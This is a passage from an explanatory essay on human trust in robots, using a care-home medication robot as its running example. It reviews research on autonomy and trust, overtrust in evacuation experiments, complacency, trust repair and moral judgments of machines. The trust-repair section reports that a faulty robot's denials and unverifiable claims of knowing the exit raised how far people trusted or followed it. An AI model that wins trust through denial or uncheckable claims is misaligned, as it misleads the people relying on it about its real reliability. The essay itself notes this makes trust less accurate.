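Suppose the care home has used its robot for a month at Level 5 of the ten-level scale. The robot checks the evening tablets, and the nurse approves each entry before it goes into the record. The manager then moves the robot to Level 7, where it makes the entries itself and informs the nurse afterwards. Experimental results are mixed on whether she will trust it more or less. If the change makes the record more accurate, her trust will probably rise. If she learns only that the robot now decides for itself, she may think it a little more sincere or suspect its motives a little more, but she will probably treat it much as before. The greater danger is that she may later stop looking at the entries.

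### Asking people and watching them

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and by observing behaviour. In one widely used questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, people rate a robot on capacity trust and moral trust, the two kinds that Malle distinguishes. Behavioural measures include whether people do what the robot says (compliance) and how soon they step in to do the job themselves (takeover). Hancock, Billings and colleagues note in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011) that people who trust a robot less step in sooner.

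What people say about trusting a robot often disagrees with what they do. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), 238 online participants went through a simulated office evacuation in which a robot pointed one way and a crowd ran the other. Afterwards, 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only about 31% had ended up at its exit. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports that evacuees' recorded movements often conflict with their own accounts. Some people set off towards the robot's exit and then joined the crowd, so part of the gap may come from how they remembered changing their minds.

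Behaviour also depends on things other than trust, such as a nurse's lack of time or a laboratory volunteer's politeness. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which players picked bricks of different values. At the start they could see a brick of the highest possible value. When a humanoid robot pointed to another brick that they couldn't see, players took the hidden one in around 30% of cases, although they could gain nothing by it. The researchers attribute this to overtrust but accept that the players may just have been kind to the robot.

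Questionnaires have a different weakness. Hancock and colleagues found that researchers measured trust in robots almost entirely by self-report, once, after a single interaction. These answers record a first impression, which could be very different from the nurse's opinion after a year of night shifts.

### When the nurse should rely on the robot

Much of this research starts from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust in automation. They define it as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable (Kalluri, 2026, *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*). When trust is poorly calibrated, people may overtrust a robot and use it where it will fail, or undertrust it and leave a useful robot idle. Hancock and colleagues give an example of undertrust. A combat robot called SWORD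 went to Iraq in 2007 in working order, but soldiers never used it in the field because its unexpected movements had made them doubt its safety.

A simple rule shows what calibrated reliance requires. The nurse should rely on the robot for a task if

robot's error rate × cost of a robot error < nurse's error rate × cost of a nurse error.

Suppose the robot misreads 1 dose in 100 and a busy nurse misreads 3 in 100. If each misread dose does 10 points of harm, the robot's expected harm is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points per dose and the nurse's is 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, so she should let the robot check the tablets. Now suppose the nurse usually notices her own errors within the hour, while nobody notices the robot's until the weekly review, so each robot error does 50 points of harm. The robot's expected harm rises to 0.5, and the nurse should check the tablets herself, even though the robot still makes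 fewer errors. With these error rates, the robot is the better choice only if its errors do less than three times as much harm as hers.

The rule leaves out the value of the nurse's time, which may justify relying on a slightly worse robot. It also has to be applied task by task, since a robot that reads tablets well may handle confidences badly. The rule is harder to use for confidences, because people disagree about which choice is wrong.

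A robot's error rate is hard to judge without knowing how many movements it makes. Rachman and colleagues describe a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and is 99% reliable. It would make 100 mistakes a day, or about one every 14 minutes if it worked around the clock. Even at 99.99% reliability, it would make one mistake a day. Most mistakes might be harmless, such as putting a cup down in the wrong place, but Rachman and colleagues point out that a mistake in a hospital could kill someone.

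The same arithmetic means people are slow to calibrate their trust. If the robot reads 30 doses an evening at 99% accuracy, it will get all 30 right on about three evenings in four. A nurse who judges it by her first shift will probably think it doesn't make mistakes.

### What the meta-analyses found

Hancock and colleagues did a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They collected 29 studies of trust in robots, of which 10 had usable correlations and 11 had usable experimental comparisons. They report correlations as r, which runs from −1 to 1, and experimental effects as d, the difference between two groups' average trust measured in standard deviations. By the convention they use, an r of 0.25 or a d of 0.5 is medium.

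Hancock's group later extended the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021). The last column below gives the 2021 correlations as Kalluri lists them.

| Factor | r (2011) | d (2011) | r (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as reliability | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Robot's attributes, such as personality | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Person's abilities and characteristics | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
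| Team, task and surroundings | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| All factors together | 0.26 | 0.71 | not listed |

Performance ranks first in every column, but the exact effect sizes are less certain. The 2011 experimental figure for performance is based on two studies, and Kalluri gives the 2021 analysis as covering 69 studies in one passage and 142 in another. Kalluri also cites research suggesting that trust depends mostly on the robot's qualities in factories, but more on the people and the setting in social care. If so, the care home's staff and routines may affect the nurse's trust more than the table indicates.

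None of these figures isolates the effect of autonomy on trust. A more autonomous robot may make more or fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, and a pooled correlation cannot separate the effect of autonomy from that of competence. Only an experiment that changes the level of autonomy can begin to separate the two.

### Experiments that change the level of autonomy

Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, varied autonomy on a real robot arm. Their 24 participants used a hand controller to make the arm, which was in the next room, follow a curving path for ten seconds. The software mixed each person's command with the robot's own:

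arm's position = γ × robot's command + (1 − γ) × human's command.

Pan and colleagues set the robot's autonomy, γ, on a scale from 0 (complete human control) to 1 (complete robot control). They compared low autonomy (0 and 0.2) with high autonomy (0.6 and 0.8) without telling participants which they were using. High autonomy raised capacity trust, and the level of autonomy accounted for about 23% of the variation in people's ratings.

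Greater autonomy also made the arm far more accurate. The robot's command was always the correct point on the path, so under the formula a person who aimed 10 centimetres off would put the arm 8 centimetres off at γ = 0.2 and only 2 centimetres off at γ = 0.8. Participants may have trusted the arm more because it performed better. The experiment is good evidence that people welcome autonomy that improves results, but it can't show what they think of autonomy itself. Pan and colleagues also left out the questions on moral trust, which was reasonable because the task had no moral content.

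Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (2025), took the opposite approach and changed only what people believed about the robot's autonomy. In a research house, 33 people met Pepper, a humanoid robot, while supposedly looking after a friend's cat. The researchers told 16 of them that Pepper was acting independently and 17 that a person was controlling it. In fact, a person always controlled it, so its behaviour was the same for both groups. Pepper asked each visitor to show an identity document, fill the cat's bowl, play Sudoku and dance.

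Participants who thought Pepper was autonomous rated it as more sincere than the other group did, at 6.4 on average against 5.2. The groups did not differ significantly in how capable, reliable and ethical they rated it, or in how they behaved. In the first group, 13 of 16 people showed their identity document, against 12 of 17 in the other, and about half of each group declined to dance. The difference in sincerity is weak evidence, because it was one of four comparisons and would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. A study of 33 people could also easily miss a moderate effect. Still, if calling a robot autonomous had a large effect on compliance, the study should have shown some sign of it.

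Autonomy can also make people suspicious. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car from a human or a robot. Some read that the seller was highly competent and set its own prices, while others read that it had limited competence and needed the manager's agreement. People more strongly suspected the autonomous sellers of having a hidden agenda. They rated robots as much less self-interested than humans, but describing a robot as autonomous raised its self-interest rating by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Autonomy had no detectable effect on whether people said they would buy the car.

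People were suspicious of the autonomous seller even though its description also praised its competence, which ought to have raised trust. They seem to wonder whose interests a machine is serving when it is free to make its own decisions. A resident might well wonder the same about a robot that decides for itself what to tell the nurse. But the purchases were imaginary, so participants had no money at risk if they trusted the seller too much.

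Two studies from 2026 suggest that how a robot uses its autonomy also matters. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, 25 people used a joystick to make a robot shelve and sort objects, either controlling it directly or sharing control with software that predicted what they intended. Only 4% preferred direct control for shelving and 8% for sorting, but shared control without feedback was just as unpopular, at 8% and 4%. For each task, 88% preferred a version that gave them visual or auditory feedback, though preferring an interface is not quite the same as trusting a robot. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron ran an in-person pilot with a mobile robot that managed its own conversation without a hidden operator. People trusted it more when it adapted to them and offered help unprompted than when it only answered requests. Both versions were fully autonomous, so this result is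 about initiative and responsiveness.

Earlier results conflict too. Fallahi and colleagues cite one study in which a medium level of autonomy built the most trust in a table-clearing task, and another in which trust fell when robots did essential tasks without supervision. Differences in measurement explain part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues asked about competence and found a clear rise, while Lebrun and colleagues asked about motives and found suspicion. The task also matters, since a robot that corrects a shaky hand gives people an immediate reason to like its help. People may want supervision for essential work because of the risk, but none of these three teams varied autonomy and danger together, so this is a guess.

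### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence that people can trust a robot far too much comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide each of 26 participants to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot performed badly on the way. It went into the wrong room and circled it twice before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). While the participant sat reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The participant opened the door to find the robot, lit up in red, pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although exit signs marked the way they had come in.

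All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost.

The researchers tried worse failures on a few more people, bringing the total to 42 volunteers, most of them students. Five who had seen the robot break down still followed it, according to Computerworld, and two followed its directions to a dark room with furniture piled inside. Most of those it sent towards the dark room did not leave by the safe way they had come in. People did begin to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

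The result is striking, but thirteen out of thirteen is compatible with a true rate of following the robot of about 80%. Because everyone in both groups followed it, the experiment could not show whether the earlier mistakes had weakened trust without changing what people did. It also did not compare levels of autonomy. A hidden researcher was steering the robot, so participants were responding to a machine that only appeared to know the way. The Georgia Tech team thought the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure.

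Later studies support the existence of overtrust but not the figure of 100%. Wagner, who worked on the staged fire, reports a virtual version in which remote participants watched a robot either lead them to an exit or direct them from a fixed position towards the next robot. These are the percentages that followed:

| Situation | Robot leads the way | Robots give directions |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
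| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

The robot in the smoke stood and pointed, so the closest comparison is probably the 19% of people who followed a robot's directions after it had made a mistake and when no crowd was present. Even when a robot led the way, 60% followed it, far fewer than in the smoke, where everyone did.

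Danger is one possible explanation for the gap. *The Development of Overtrust* proposes that people may trust a faulty robot more when they feel at risk, perhaps because following it lets them hand over responsibility for the decision. People taking part on a laptop at home are unlikely to feel at risk. But the physical experiment, unlike the virtual one, also had a real robot, real corridors and researchers nearby, whom participants may have assumed would keep them safe. Wagner says that attempts to confirm simulated results in physical experiments have had mixed success. His group's *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that the effects of people's attitudes to automation, the type of emergency and the robot's humanlike appearance were still speculative. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues ran physical evacuations with 14 people for *Learning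 Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), but used them to model how evacuees move.

People can overtrust robots even when there is no emergency such as a fire. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) studied overtrust at a university dormitory, where the threat was to the building's security. They describe overtrust as an unfounded belief that a robot carries no risk or does not intend to deceive. In a care home, the equivalent might be a resident who takes any tablet the robot hands her.

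### Why people stop checking

Stated trust can fall when a robot first gains autonomy, because people lose control before they have seen how it behaves alone. The nurse knows how the robot performed at Level 5, when she could correct it, but she has not yet seen it at Level 7. If nothing goes wrong, she becomes less suspicious as she gains experience with it. *More Than a Feeling* describes a feedback loop in which trust affects how people use a machine and the machine's behaviour then changes their trust.

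Trust also leads people to grant autonomy. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people were more likely to let a delivery robot work autonomously when their trust was high. A survey that found more trust in highly autonomous robots might therefore show only that people let the robots they trust work alone. There is little direct evidence that trust dips and then rises, because many studies measure trust only once.

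*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* argues that familiarity should in principle make trust more accurate. Kalluri cites a 2013 study in which operators matched their trust to a robot's reliability within about 20 interactions. That can work for a robot that fails often. But a robot that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of making no mistakes in 20 interactions, so a nurse may see no failures to help judge its reliability.

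A person who trusts a robot highly has little reason to keep watching it. Hancock and colleagues warn that she may ignore it for long periods and then struggle to work out what is happening when she turns back to it. Researchers call this failure to monitor complacency. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* cites research by Onnasch and colleagues showing that errors have the most severe consequences at the highest levels of automation.

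Suppose the robot misreads 1% of doses, and the nurse, who checks every entry, catches 90% of its mistakes. Only 0.1% of doses are then recorded wrongly. Engineers halve the robot's error rate to 0.5%, and the nurse notices that it is almost never wrong and stops checking. Now 0.5% of doses are recorded wrongly, five times as many as before. A good safety record can therefore mislead a manager who is deciding whether to grant the robot more autonomy, because it partly reflects the nurse's checking. Whether she is still responsible for errors she no longer looks for is a separate question.

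### Winning trust back after an error

When the nurse does find a mistake, her trust may drop sharply. Kalluri reports from the 2021 meta-analysis that failures lower trust about one and a half times as much as successes raise it. The timing of a robot's attempt to regain trust seems to matter. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) tested apologies, promises to do better and extra reasons for trust on 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. Each could restore trust if the robot offered it when asking the person to follow it again, but none worked when offered right after the mistake. Perhaps people had forgotten the apology by the time they had to decide, or were still annoyed when they heard it.

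Trust also depends on what the robot says, although findings differ on how much it should say. In the delivery experiment, a long explanation was the best way to rebuild trust that was already low. In the simulated evacuation by Nayyar and colleagues, a long explanation attracted no more followers than a short one (39% against 42%) and delayed people by about seven seconds. The results probably differ because someone supervising deliveries has time to listen, unlike someone trying to escape a burning building.

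These methods can restore trust without making the robot any more trustworthy. The delivery experiment found that denial was the most effective way to prevent a loss of trust after a failure. In the evacuation, 12% of participants followed a robot that had made mistakes and said nothing, but 44% followed when it said it knew the closest exit, a claim they could not check. Saying "because I am a robot" also seemed to help, with 25% following, although that increase was not statistically significant. There may be a limit to how often a robot can repair trust in this way. Kalluri cites an experiment in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three violations.

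A care home should want the nurse's trust in the robot to return only as far as the evidence justifies. If she already knows that the robot misreads 1 dose in 100, a single mistake in 100 doses gives her no reason to trust it less. If the robot is really 99% accurate, three or more mistakes would occur only about 8% of the time, so if she sees three, she should start to doubt that figure. An apology doesn't help her with either judgment. The robot would help more by telling her that it had missed a white tablet against a white saucer, because she could then check the white tablets herself and leave the rest to the robot.

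## Which moral choices make people trust or distrust a robot?

A nurse who finds that a robot misread a pill learns something about its vision, but finding that it kept a resident's secret from her shows her something about how it treats people. She can't use its error rate to decide whether to depend on it the next time it faces such a choice, so she has to decide how much moral trust to give it.

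In the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, people rate how well words describe a robot, from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very). "Principled" and "has integrity" count towards the robot's score for being ethical, and "genuine" and "candid" towards its score for sincerity. People can also answer that a word does not fit, for example if they think a machine can't be sincere.

In most experiments on machines' moral choices, researchers ask people whether the machine should be deciding at all, whether its choice was wrong, how much blame it deserves, or how trustworthy it seems. The answers can differ, because a person may approve of what a robot did and still not want to depend on it.

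### Aversion to machines making moral decisions

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine online studies, most with about 240 people from the United States and Canada. Typically, one group read about a human making a grave decision and another read about a computer making the same one. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that human or computer to make such decisions.

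| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People rated the machine higher when the outcome was good, but a gap between it and the human doctor remained. They rated the computer that chose a successful operation about the same as the doctor whose patient died, although the two ratings came from different people in separate studies.

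In two of the studies, the researchers described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which may have lowered its score. They repeated the missile study without that description and got nearly the same result, 2.77 for the officer and 1.65 for the computer.

Bigman and Gray think people object to machines making moral decisions partly because they see machines as lacking a full mind. They distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. Participants rated the parole computer 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, against 3.88 and 3.70 for a human committee. Such ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap in acceptability, but this is only a correlation, and an experiment that tried to make a computer seem more capable of feeling had mixed results. When the surgical computer spoke expressively and described its own emotions,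 listeners credited it with somewhat more feeling but were not significantly more willing to let it decide. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unsettled people enough to cancel the benefit. A warm voice may therefore not make a care home robot's decisions more acceptable.

Giving the machine a smaller role was more promising. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. Expertise also helped, but only when people could compare the computer with the doctor. The share of participants who chose the computer was 7% when both had a 75% success rate and 72% when the computer's rate was 95%. But when each participant rated only one of them, a 95% success rate made no detectable difference. A resident who hears only that the care-home robot is accurate is in much the same position,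 and she might need to see its record next to the nurse's.

These studies don't establish that the aversion is specific to moral decisions. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that people may dislike machines making decisions in many areas, and they did not compare moral decisions with equally serious non-moral ones.

### Robots that refuse an order

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* argues that people's objections to machines making moral decisions depend on what the machine decides. People judge some decisions more harshly when a machine makes them than when a human does, and judge others much the same, a pattern the paper calls the asymmetry effect.

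*Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, describes four experiments on a situation close to the care-home case. The researchers told 2,150 participants about a doctor who orders a nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants found it more acceptable for the human to obey than for the robot, but they preferred a nurse of either kind who refused. These findings held regardless of how competent the robot seemed and whether the patient lived or died afterwards.

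People may even give machines more freedom to refuse orders than they give humans. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment Malle led in 2019, in which a human pilot or an AI is ordered to launch a missile strike that could kill bystanders. Participants blamed the human more for disobeying than for obeying. They blamed the AI equally for either choice, and blamed it less than the human for disobeying. Perhaps they expected the pilot, but not the AI, to feel bound by the chain of command.

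People can approve of a refusal without trusting whoever refuses. In *Ethics 4.0* (2023), participants judged human and robot carers who either respected a patient's autonomy or put the patient's health first. They saw the carers who respected autonomy as warmer but less competent and less trustworthy. So people who like a robot for keeping a resident's secret may still prefer to depend on one that would have told the nurse.

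The two nursing results conflict less than they seem to. Forcing medicine on someone is an extreme way to protect her health, and people can reject it while still wanting a carer to put health first. Neither experiment included the much milder option of telling the nurse about a missed tablet, so neither settles what residents would think of it.

### Sacrificing one person for several

Most research on machines' moral choices uses variations of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill several people and someone can save them by diverting it towards one other person. A utilitarian would normally divert it, but someone who follows a strict rule against killing would not.

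Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, asked people to judge either a human or a robot in a dilemma where sacrificing one person would save four. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants considered the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the human, and far fewer called it morally wrong when the robot made it. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting.

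The same summary reports that Komatsu and colleagues found no such difference in judgments of wrongness. Results also vary with the robot's appearance. In a later study by Malle's group, people judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human, and the difference appeared only for a robot that didn't look human. By contrast, Laakasuo's group found that people considered decisions less moral when a robot with a human-like face made them than when a human or a plainer robot did. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon et al., 2024) describes intelligent machines as a new category for moral psychology, after humans, other animals and supernatural beings. People have had little practice judging these machines, which may be one reason the results are so inconsistent.

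Sundvall and colleagues point out that in the trolley dilemma, the utilitarian option is to act and the rule-following option is to do nothing. A participant who condemns the robot for following the rule may therefore only be objecting to its inaction. People can understand why a human freezes, but they may question why a robot that does the same was installed.

To avoid this, Sundvall and colleagues wrote a dilemma in which both options are rescues. Two drunk motorboaters crash into an innocent fisherman's boat, and a lifeguard has time to save either the two men or the fisherman. Eight experiments with 3,752 people used versions of this story, and about 19,000 more people answered a web survey. Participants judged a robot lifeguard more harshly for saving the drunk men than for saving the fisherman, but in the first experiment they did not do the same for a human lifeguard. When all the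 victims were equally innocent or equally at fault, people preferred the robot to save the larger number.

Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly than they hold humans to whichever standard is most obvious in the situation. That standard is not always to save the most lives. In the care home, the resident and the nurse could each have a different standard in mind.

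### Advisers who count consequences

A person can accept a utilitarian choice in one emergency and still be wary of whoever made it. Myers and Everett (2025) tested this in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, which reports four studies with 2,604 people in Britain. Participants read a dilemma, gave their own opinion, and then saw advice from a human or an AI adviser. In one dilemma, a group hiding from enemy soldiers can avoid discovery only by smothering a crying baby. The adviser either recommended killing the baby for the greater good or rejected doing so because killing is wrong.

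People trusted the AI less than the human even when the advice was identical. They also distrusted advisers, human or AI, who recommended killing someone as a means of saving others. Some of this distrust came from disagreement, since people trust advice they agree with. But even after Myers and Everett controlled for each participant's own opinion, people placed more trust in the adviser who opposed killing.

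The second study included a gentler dilemma, in which a woman can either spend a week building houses for people in need or keep her lonely mother company after an operation. Most participants thought she should stay with her mother, and they trusted the adviser who agreed. In this dilemma, the preference for that adviser disappeared once Myers and Everett took participants' own opinions into account. People seem to distrust a willingness to harm someone for the greater good more than they distrust impartial kindness.

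This result doesn't apply directly to the resident's secret, because reporting a missed dose of blood thinner protects the same person whose trust the robot breaks. It would apply better to a robot that revealed one resident's secret to gather data that would help all the others.

Participants were more surprised when the AI gave non-utilitarian advice, and after controlling for agreement, recommending a killing reduced trust in the human adviser more than trust in the AI. But people who expect a machine to be utilitarian do not necessarily want to depend on it. Even participants who agreed with the AI expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human, as though its good advice had been luck.

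### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

People are least willing to depend on a machine they approve of when they could be the one who dies. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran six online surveys about driverless cars facing unavoidable crashes. In the first, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval fell to 23%.

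People liked the idea of others buying cars that minimise deaths, but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers to save more people. On a scale from 0 to 100, their typical likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without the law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and his co-authors concluded that, if driverless cars are safer overall, a law that makes them choose as most people think they should could lead to more deaths by putting buyers off.

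Care-home residents might feel the same way, approving of robots that report missed blood thinners while hoping that their own will keep quiet.

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) extended this research to 233 countries and territories through an online game, the Moral Machine. Players saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose between two outcomes, which determined who would die. The data covered almost 40 million decisions in ten languages. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Players most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

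Countries fell into three broad clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consisted largely of Latin America and countries with French influence. Players in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for saving the young, and those in the Southern cluster had a much weaker preference for saving humans over pets. The sample was very large but not representative, because people chose to play and many were young, educated men.

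Critics say that such dilemmas almost never happen. A real car rarely faces exactly two deadly options with certain outcomes, and it can usually brake. Defenders reply that ordinary driving also distributes risk. A car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic, and over millions of trips a few centimetres can affect who gets hurt. Even rare dilemmas matter for trust, because people use them to infer what a decision-maker values. A resident who hears that the robot once revealed a secret may stop confiding in it, even if the case was unusual.

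A more serious objection is that the fact that most players would save a child over a pensioner doesn't make it right to program cars to do so. In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already prohibited distinctions by age or sex in unavoidable accidents. Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers should know where the public is likely to reject a rule, even if the rule is right, but they did not propose turning votes into rules. That is a fair defence of collecting the data, but it doesn't settle what to do when the public and the ethicists disagree.

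Some of the preferences may also come from the game's design, since players had to choose one group or the other. *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) added the option of treating both groups equally, and most people chose it when the groups differed in something like sex or social status.

### Predictability and explanations

Alaieri and Vellino claim that people will trust a robot only if they can predict its ethical decisions and explain them afterwards. Myers and Everett's last study, which had 377 participants and four advisers, partly tests the role of prediction. In its scenario, an armed man threatens to blow up an office unless an employee kills one colleague, which would save five others. The first variation changes the employee from a man to a woman, which should make no moral difference. The second raises the number saved to about 1,000, which arguably should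 make a difference.

| Adviser | Kill one to save 5? | Same choice, but a woman decides | Kill one to save 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | No | No | No |
| Always sacrifices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes for a relevant reason | No | No | Yes |
| Changes for an irrelevant reason | No | Yes | No |

Participants most trusted the adviser who always refused to sacrifice, and least trusted the one who changed their advice for an irrelevant reason. They agreed least with the adviser who always sacrificed, but still trusted that adviser much more than the one who changed for an irrelevant reason. People seem to place some trust in a consistent adviser even when they think the advice is wrong.

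Consistency alone earns an adviser little trust. The two consistent advisers were equally predictable, but people trusted the one who always refused to kill far more. Trust in the adviser who always chose to sacrifice someone did not differ significantly from trust in the one who changed for a good reason. Myers and Everett conclude that people trust consistent advisers more than those who change their minds, even for good reasons, but the adviser who always refused had the clear advantage.

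If the care-home robot keeps secrets about vitamins but not about blood thinners, it resembles the adviser whose answers change for a relevant reason. This may well be the best policy, but people might trust it less than a simpler one. Participants compared the advisers using a summary of their answers that left out their reasons, so people might trust the robot more if it explained the difference between the tablets.

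The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust treats predictability as part of capacity trust, not moral trust. A robot that forwards every private conversation to the office is predictable, but a nurse could still think it has no integrity.

The evidence on explanations is less direct. In Myers and Everett's first two studies, every adviser gave a reason in a sentence of similar length and style. Participants still had less trust in advisers they disagreed with, and they tended to trust an adviser less for giving a utilitarian reason for killing someone. An explanation can therefore lower moral trust by revealing a principle that people dislike, so the nurse may trust the robot less after understanding its decision.

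Some evidence suggests that a lack of explanation makes people judge an AI more harshly. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) studied judgments of human and AI doctors in end-of-life care and found that people judged the AI more harshly partly because they saw it as incompetent and hard to explain. Adding an explanation might not remove the difference, since people who already dislike a decision may also be more inclined to call it inexplicable.

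In the thesis *Ethics in Social Autonomous Robots*, Alaieri (2018) analyses hundreds of comments from online forums, including comments on the Moral Machine game, and argues that societies need disclosure, transparency and explanation if they are to accept and trust robots. These comments can show what worries people. But the commenters chose to write, and nobody varied the explanations they received, so the comments can't show whether an explanation would have changed their minds.

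The wording of a reason can also affect trust, even when the choice is the same. In *Ethics 4.0*, carers who put the patient's health first seemed more trustworthy if they described what the patient would gain. So a care-home robot that breaks a confidence might win more trust by saying "telling the nurse will help protect you from a stroke" than by citing its reporting rule.

It is harder to say whether a good explanation can preserve trust after a bad moral choice, because these experiments mostly used dilemmas in which reasonable people disagree. But in the simulated evacuation by Nayyar and colleagues, many more people followed a faulty robot when it made a claim they couldn't check. If such a claim also preserved trust in a robot that had wrongly revealed a secret, it would make that trust less accurate. The nurse would benefit more from a reason specific enough for her to reject, such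 as "I kept quiet because one missed dose of this tablet is harmless".

### Moral advice from language models

Language models can now produce such reasons fluently. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated a language model's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from *The New York Times*'s ethics columnist. This does not necessarily contradict Bigman and Gray, because judging the quality of written advice is different from letting a machine make the decision. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants welcomed a computer as an adviser.

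The way a robot speaks can also affect how people judge it. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment with chatbots that gave moral advice in either a warm or a competent style. In low-stakes cases, people tended to trust the warm chatbot more. In serious cases, they attributed more moral agency and emotional capacity to the competent one, particularly when it recommended a utilitarian trade-off. A robot might therefore do well to sound gentle when discussing a vitamin but careful when discussing a blood thinner. However, the experiment used on-screen conversations, and people may react differently to a robot that can move around and report to a nurse.

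Fluent advice can also hide poor judgment. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett challenge the common assumption that a more intelligent machine will be more moral. Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025) reports that language models consistently preferred inaction to action in moral dilemmas. If Malle's results are right, people are less forgiving of inaction in a robot than in a human.

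Dolan also reports that the models tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically the same. A care-home robot with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I tell the nurse?" and "Should I keep this from the nurse?", and it could give a persuasive reason each time. Whether it kept a resident's secret would then depend on how an engineer had phrased the question in its software.

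## Can a robot itself be morally responsible?

If the care-home robot keeps the resident's secret about her blood thinner and she has a stroke, its silence is one of the causes. Philosophers disagree about whether the robot could also be blameworthy, as a nurse who kept the same secret might be. Most agree that current computers are not morally responsible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023). Their reasons differ, and some would also rule out every future robot.

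### Whose intentions?

The philosopher Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argues that a robot carries out human intentions and has none of its own:

1. A being is morally responsible only for its actions, and behaviour is an action only if it comes from the being's own intention to act.
2. Such an intention arises from freedom.
3. A computer system has no intentions of this kind. Its designers build it to turn inputs into outputs, and its users put it to work.
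4. So a computer system cannot be a moral agent by itself.

Johnson accepts that computers meet all the traditional conditions for action except the "intending to act". An internal state of the care-home robot causes its outward behaviour, and that behaviour affects someone it can help or harm. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs about Mary, the same desire to stop her and a gun within reach. Only John shoots, and Johnson attributes the difference to his freedom.

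She doesn't conclude that machines are morally neutral. A landmine that kills a child years after a war does so because someone designed it and soldiers buried it. She says the same of a program that learns for itself how best to break into other computers, because it learns in the way its programmers set it up to. If they can't foresee what it will do, they are taking a risk. By this reasoning, the robot stayed silent because the engineers let it learn about secrets and the manager gave it the medicine round.

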